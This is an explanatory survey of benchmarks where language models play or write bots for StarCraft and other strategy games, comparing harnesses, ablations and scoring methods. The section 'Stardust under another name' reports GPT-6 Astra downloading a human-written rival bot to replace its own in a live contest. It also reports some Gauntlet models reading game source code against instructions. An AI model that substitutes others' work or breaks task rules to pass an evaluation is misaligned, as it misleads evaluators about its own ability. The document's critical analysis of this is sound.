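In RTSGameBench, the code around a model mattered about as much as the model. Kim and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in four agent harnesses, the programs that prepare a model's input and carry out its decisions. They then ran other models in their own harness, RTSGameAgent. The table lists some of the win rates against the easiest opponent, in percent.

| Model | Harness | Duels won |
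|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chain of Summarization | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | LLM-PySC2 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | SwarmBrain | 80 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | RTSGameAgent | 100 |
| Grok 4.6 | RTSGameAgent | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | RTSGameAgent | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | RTSGameAgent | 20 |

Part of the first gap comes from adapting older harnesses to a new game. Chain of Summarization, for example, could command the army only as a whole.

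Kim and colleagues also removed parts of RTSGameAgent while keeping the model and the second-level opponent the same. Without commands for groups of units, the win rate fell from 43% to 7%. Without conditional plans, which let groups continue to their next order between calls to the model, it fell to 13%. These features help the model express a strategy, but they also handle some of the play for it, so the drops can't be attributed entirely to either effect.

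An ablation that measures the model's contribution would replace only the model, keeping the same list of actions, code that carries them out, information provided, time between decisions, map, races and opponent. The simplest replacement is random choice, which won no games above level 1 with TStarBot1's scripted actions. A fixed build order would be a harder test, because it would show whether reacting to the game improves on a sensible routine.

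Ma, Zhao and colleagues propose testing JEV-Star with the planner on and off, using the same code and random seeds, then separately testing the rules that save money and keep the army attacking. A plan written once by a person would be another useful control. If JEV also beat level 7 with that plan, GPT-6 would be adding little against this opponent.

Measuring the effect of thinking time requires a test in which the same model and code play the same opponents, both with the clock running while the model thinks and with the clock stopped. Comparing Brood War Bench with TextCraft can't isolate this effect, because the two also differ in game and interface.

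Contest organisers need rules to separate language-model play from scripted play. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* describes two such rules from the Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025, which included StarCraft II. An entry scored zero in any game where it used its language model too little, and the organisers could disqualify teams that added their own high-level actions. Under the usage rule, the six prize-winning teams received four zeros in total, none of them in StarCraft II. The usage rule is only a rough safeguard, since a program can call a model often and still ignore most of its output.

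## Language models that write the bot

A language model is a learned system, but the bot it writes is a script, which makes the bot neither a learned policy nor a hand-scripted bot. During a game it follows its rules without calling the model, so it can give orders in every frame and avoids the delay that handicapped the models in Swerdlow's Brood War matches.

A bot written by a language model is still a script, so a win over a human-written bot is evidence of how well the model programs, and only indirect evidence about learned play. Some of the programming may come from memory, because the code of many Brood War bots is public and language models train on a lot of public code. The model develops the rest by running its bot, reading a record of the game and editing the code, much as a human programmer would.

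SMAC-R1 and InnateCoder had already used language models to write scripts, but people had designed the procedures they followed. In the 2026 tests, the model handles more of the project itself, including choosing what to test.

### Five models and a small arena

LLM Skirmish (February 2026), an early work in this area, had five models write scripts for a small RTS game based on Screeps, an online game that people play only through code. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a building that produces units, and wins by destroying the enemy's building. If neither side has done so after 2,000 frames, the score decides the winner.

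Each tournament had five rounds, and in each round every model submitted a script and played every other model once. Between rounds, the models could read the results of their own matches and revise their scripts. Over five tournaments, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches, GPT 5.2 won 68, Grok 4.1 Fast won 39, GLM 4.7 won 32 and Gemini 3 Pro won 26.

To find out whether the scripts improved, the organisers simulated matches between all 125. Against this common pool, Opus's last-round scripts had a win rate 20 percentage points higher than its first-round scripts. GLM gained 16 points, GPT 7 and Grok 6. Gemini's short, aggressive scripts had the best win rate in the first round (70%), but its later ones averaged 15%. The organisers suspect that Gemini filled its context, the text it can take into account at once, with too many earlier results.

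Four of the five models therefore seem to have learned from their matches. But each model faced the same four rivals throughout, and the common pool consisted of those rivals' scripts, so part of the gain may be specific to those opponents. The pool also contained no established human-written bots, so Opus's 85% shows only that it wrote better scripts than the other models. All of the scripts could still be poor.

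### Starting from an empty file

*Compiled Agency*, by Haonan Huang and Joey Xiao, introduces a harder test called Gauntlet. A model works inside a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex, where it can write files and run programs. It receives a description of the game, a raw interface for reading the game state and giving orders, and an empty file for its program. It has no time limit and decides for itself when the program is finished.

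For StarCraft II, the model writes the bot in Python and develops it against one level of the built-in AI. The researchers then freeze the program and test it in 16 scenarios at the same level, using maps and random seeds that the model did not have during development.

In one session, the model won a game but took 46,824 of the 48,000 steps allowed, so it reran the scenario with extra logging. The logs showed that its army was "attacking" without a record of any enemy building, so the soldiers wandered. The model added a search pattern that divided the whole map among several squads. The next win took 67% fewer steps, and the finished program won 14 of its 16 test games.

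The table gives Huang and Xiao's results for each level at which models developed programs. A dash means that they report no figure.

| Level | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Harder | – | 100% | – |
| 6 Very Hard | – | 64% | – |
| 7 Elite | 0% | 59% | 12, 16 and 16 wins out of 16 |
| 10 Cheat Insane | – | 0% | 16, 5 and 12 wins out of 16 |

At level 10, none of Fable 5's programs won a game. Astra's three programs won 69% of their games overall, but one won every game and another won fewer than a third. All three came from the same model with the same instructions, so a single session is a poor guide to what a model can do. Luck within the games explains little of this spread, because 252 of 272 games ended the same way when the researchers ran finished programs through their test scenarios again.

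A program can also get worse while its author works on it. One of Fable's programs for Elite went from 12 wins to none before finishing with 13. About 12 minutes into one session, Astra had a version that would have won all 16 test games, but the version it delivered won 12. Astra had no access to the test games, so it could not compare the two versions on them.

Tencent's hand-written TStarBot2 could already usually beat level 10 in 2018, though only on one map. Astra improved on this by writing its programs without human strategy code or a prepared set of actions, and by winning with them on unfamiliar maps.

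Gauntlet also includes a roguelike, a game of exploring dangerous levels, that had never been public. It gives a better idea of how much the models relied on practice, because none of them could have read about it in training. Models that wrote a program in one attempt, without playing, cleared at most 27% of the test levels on average. Access to the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. What models remember from training may contribute more in StarCraft II, because so much advice and code for it is public.

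### How far a program's skill reached

The 16 test games used the same opponent as the practice games. Huang and Xiao also ran some of the programs at other levels, playing six games at each. Astra's best program from level 10, which had won all 16 of its test games, won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. The programs that Astra had developed at Elite each won at most one of six games at level 10.

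Six games are too few for a precise estimate, since one win in six is compatible with a true win rate of nearly 60%, but the difference is still large. A program that wins nearly every game against Elite can be much too weak for the same script with more income and a view of the whole map.

The way Astra's sessions ended may explain this. In all 14 sessions that Astra ended itself, across several games, it had already received evidence that its program solved the task. For StarCraft II, the researchers counted several full-game wins in a row as evidence. A model practising against Elite soon gets those wins, after which nothing pushes it to write a stronger program, while a model practising against level 10 keeps losing until it writes one. Similarly, SMAC-Hard's Stalkers learned kiting only when they needed it.

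A strong practice opponent doesn't help every model, though. Fable also practised against level 10 and won no games in the test, while its programs for Elite won 59% of their games at that level. If every version loses, it is hard to tell from the results which changes helped.

The 59 wins also come from the best of Astra's three programs for level 10. The reach test uses ten levels of one built-in AI, so it measures how well a program performs as that opponent gets stronger or weaker, but not against an opponent with a different style. The built-in AI is also predictable, which can make a narrow plan look strong, as DeepMind's early worker rush showed.

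### One hour to write a Protoss bot

StarSkirmish tests bots written by language models against programs that people have improved for years. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) first appeared on September 26, and a second version followed on October 15. A model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++ for Brood War. Every game is Protoss against Protoss on one of three two-player maps.

The model can compile its bot, play practice games and read summaries that include building times and the results of fights. In the second version, it starts with a bot that only mines. It also receives the source code of three demonstration bots, a library for analysing maps, and the combat simulator FAP. When the hour ends, the organiser takes whatever is in the folder, even if the model broke its code in the last minute.

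| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with five runs each | 10 | 9 |
| Human-written opponents | 9 | 10 |
| Demonstration bots | 3 | 3 |
| Model-written bots play each other | Yes | No |
| Coding tool | The same for every model | Each developer's own |
| Reasoning effort | High | Highest available |
| Score | Calculated from Elo ratings | Win rate |

In the first version, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place. In the second, Astra was clearly ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, with scores between 37 and 39. The coding tools, reasoning effort and scoring all changed between the versions, so it is unclear why Astra's lead over Opus grew.

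These scores are win rates over all 13 opponents, including the three demonstration bots, whose code the models could read. A bot that always beat those three and lost every other game would score 23%. If the models in the middle group won all their games against the demonstration bots, they won only about 18% to 21% of their games against the human-written ones.

McPheeters reports that even Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Each of Astra's five bots played each opponent 18 times, for a total of 270 games, so 7% is about 19 wins. The real tournaments are harder because they use more maps and all three races.

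StarSkirmish ranks models differently from general tests. Its second version's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with that of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It correlated more strongly with rankings on tests of olympiad programming problems and unusual machine learning tasks. With only nine models, one or two exceptions can change these correlations a lot, but the pattern is more consistent with a test of programming than with one of general ability.

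### From Elo ratings to win rates

The scoring in the first version was indirect. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to every game in a field of 62 bots. From a model's average rating $R$, the usual Elo formula gave its predicted win rate against each of the 12 reference bots (nine human-written ones and three demonstration bots). If $G(R)$ is the average of these predictions, the score was

$$100\cdot\frac{G(R)-G(R_{\text{weakest}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}})-G(R_{\text{weakest}})}$$

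where $R_{\text{weakest}}$ is the rating of the weakest demonstration bot. Stardust therefore scored 100 and that bot scored 0.

Fifty of the 62 entrants were model-written bots, so each of these bots played 294 of its 366 games against other model-written bots and only 72 against the reference bots. Suppose most of the models wrote bots that attack early, and one wrote a bot that defends well against early attacks. That bot would gain rating points in hundreds of games, and its predicted win rate against Stardust would rise even if it lost to Stardust every time. Five bots from one model may also have been very similar, which can distort Elo ratings.

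In the second version, each bot plays only the fixed roster, and its score is its win rate. McPheeters gives two main reasons for the change: a new model's bots can be tested without replaying the old games, and later models' scores are easier to compare because the opponents stay the same. The win rate also directly measures what the first version predicted. But it counts a win over a demonstration bot as much as a win over Stardust, so the separate figure for the top three is still needed.

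### Practising against the best

During its hour, each model chose its own practice opponents from groups of increasing strength. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these bots early, while their own bots were still losing. Three models with low practice counts, Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rarely or never played them.

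Better models may make better decisions of every kind, including which bots to practise against. Another reason for the link is that the practice groups contain the same 13 bots as the test, so a model that practises against the top seven is preparing for more than half its test games. Fable 5.1 is an exception, since it scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

The researchers assigned the practice opponents in Gauntlet but not in StarSkirmish, so Gauntlet partly tests how the opponent affects the program. Astra's programs did far better in Gauntlet when it had practiced against level 10 than when it had practiced against Elite, which suggests that a stronger practice opponent can itself lead to a stronger program.

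Huang and Xiao also tested whether new practice levels help in the roguelike. They paused Fable 5 partway through its sessions and continued each session twice, once with the levels it had been using to check its work and once with new ones. Nine of the 12 pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new levels wrote the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear gain. Opus 5 was already close to a perfect score, and several copies of Sonnet 5 never used the checks. The experiment shows that the choice of tests can affect the finished program, though it did not vary the levels' difficulty.

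### Stardust under another name

Between the two versions of StarSkirmish, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto took part in a live contest. Astra was doing badly on Friday, October 2. According to Kicevski's *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (2026), it downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own bot. McPheeters noticed, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

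Although building on other people's work is normal in Brood War and StarSkirmish supplies libraries, the task was to write a bot. If Astra had kept its copy of Stardust, its results would have measured the programming of Stardust's author, Bruce Nielsen.

If Astra had read parts of Stardust's source, they could still have been in its context when it went back to work after the code was restored. A few hours later, according to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), McPheeters reported that Astra's own bot could now beat bots from the top category. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer* (2026) likewise reports that Astra had beaten the high-level bots and had only Pluto left.

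As far as the public posts show, Astra did not beat the last opponent, which the posts do not name but was probably Pluto. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes McPheeters asking on Sunday whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000. Two hours later, he answered that it could not.

Europa Press, Kicevski and the Kotaku story that Slashdot quotes all call Pluto a human's bot. People built it, but its project page describes a network trained by self-play. If Pluto was the opponent on Sunday, the thousand losses were to a learned policy rather than a hand-written script. They would also be the first public sign of Pluto's strength, though the level of the bot it beat is uncertain.

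In the second version of StarSkirmish, the models have no web search or other internet access, so they can't download a bot. Gauntlet had a related problem in 30 of 292 roguelike sessions, in which the model read the game's source code although its instructions discouraged this. Huang and Xiao found no advantage in those sessions' scores, but copying a finished bot gives an immediate and potentially very large benefit.

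### Why Astra won one test and lost the other

Astra's best StarCraft II program won 59 of 60 games, while its Brood War bots won 7% of their games against the top three. Part of this gap arises because the first figure is for Astra's best program and the second is an average. Astra's three StarCraft II programs for level 10 together won 69% of their test games at that level, which is a fairer comparison with the 7%. Using only Astra's best Brood War bot would probably not raise the 7% much, because its best and worst runs were only nine points apart in overall score.

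The two tests differ in many other ways.

| | Gauntlet, StarCraft II | StarSkirmish, version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Empty file | Mining bot, demonstration bots, two libraries |
| Development time | No stated limit | One hour |
| Maps in the test | New to the model | The benchmark's three fixed maps |
| Opponents in the test | The built-in AI, at the practice level | Ten human-written bots and three demonstration bots |
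| Practice against the test opponents | Yes | Yes |

Some of these differences should have favoured the Brood War bots. Their author started with working code, and the maps were the same in every game. So the explanation has to come from the opponents, the time or the game.

StarSkirmish's own results are good evidence that win rates depend on the opponents. Astra scored more than 39% overall but won only 7% of its games against the top three, so it must have won at least 48% against the other ten. The hour of development, the maps and Astra's bots were the same in both groups of games, and only the opponents differed.

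The ten weaker opponents include the three demonstration bots, which makes the drop look steeper than it would against human-written bots alone. But even if Astra won every game against the demonstration bots, it won at least a quarter of its games against the other seven, which is still several times its win rate against the top three.

The effect of the time limit is harder to judge. An hour was enough for Astra in StarCraft II, at least against Elite, which its programs beat in an average of 14.3 games out of 16. It may not be enough against Stardust. McPheeters accepts that the limit plays a part, and the October contest supports this, since Astra's bot reportedly began to beat top bots after hours of further work. But neither report gives win counts, and Astra may have learned something from the copy of Stardust.

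More time doesn't always produce a better program, however. In Gauntlet's turn-based Civilization test, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 190 hours on one program and played about 300 versions of it, but the program won none of its 16 test games. Two other sessions with the same model and setting won 12 and 16 games. In StarCraft II, Fable's average at Very Hard rose from two wins to eight over three hours, but its programs for level 10 never won a test game.

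Brood War itself may be harder for a model to program. Astra's results against the weaker opponents show that it could write, within the hour, a bot that runs an economy and wins battles, so unfamiliarity with the game or its interface can't be the whole reason for the 7%. Beyond that, the two tests can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the opponents, because no opponent appears in both.

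StarCraft II also has strong human-written bots. Running Gauntlet's programs against them would change the opponent while keeping the game, the code and the development time the same. If Astra's best program also lost most of those games, its poor result in Brood War could be explained without the change of game. To measure the effect of development time, McPheeters could give the same model an hour in some runs and a day in others, with the same tools and roster. McPheeters already plans versions of StarSkirmish with much longer development periods.
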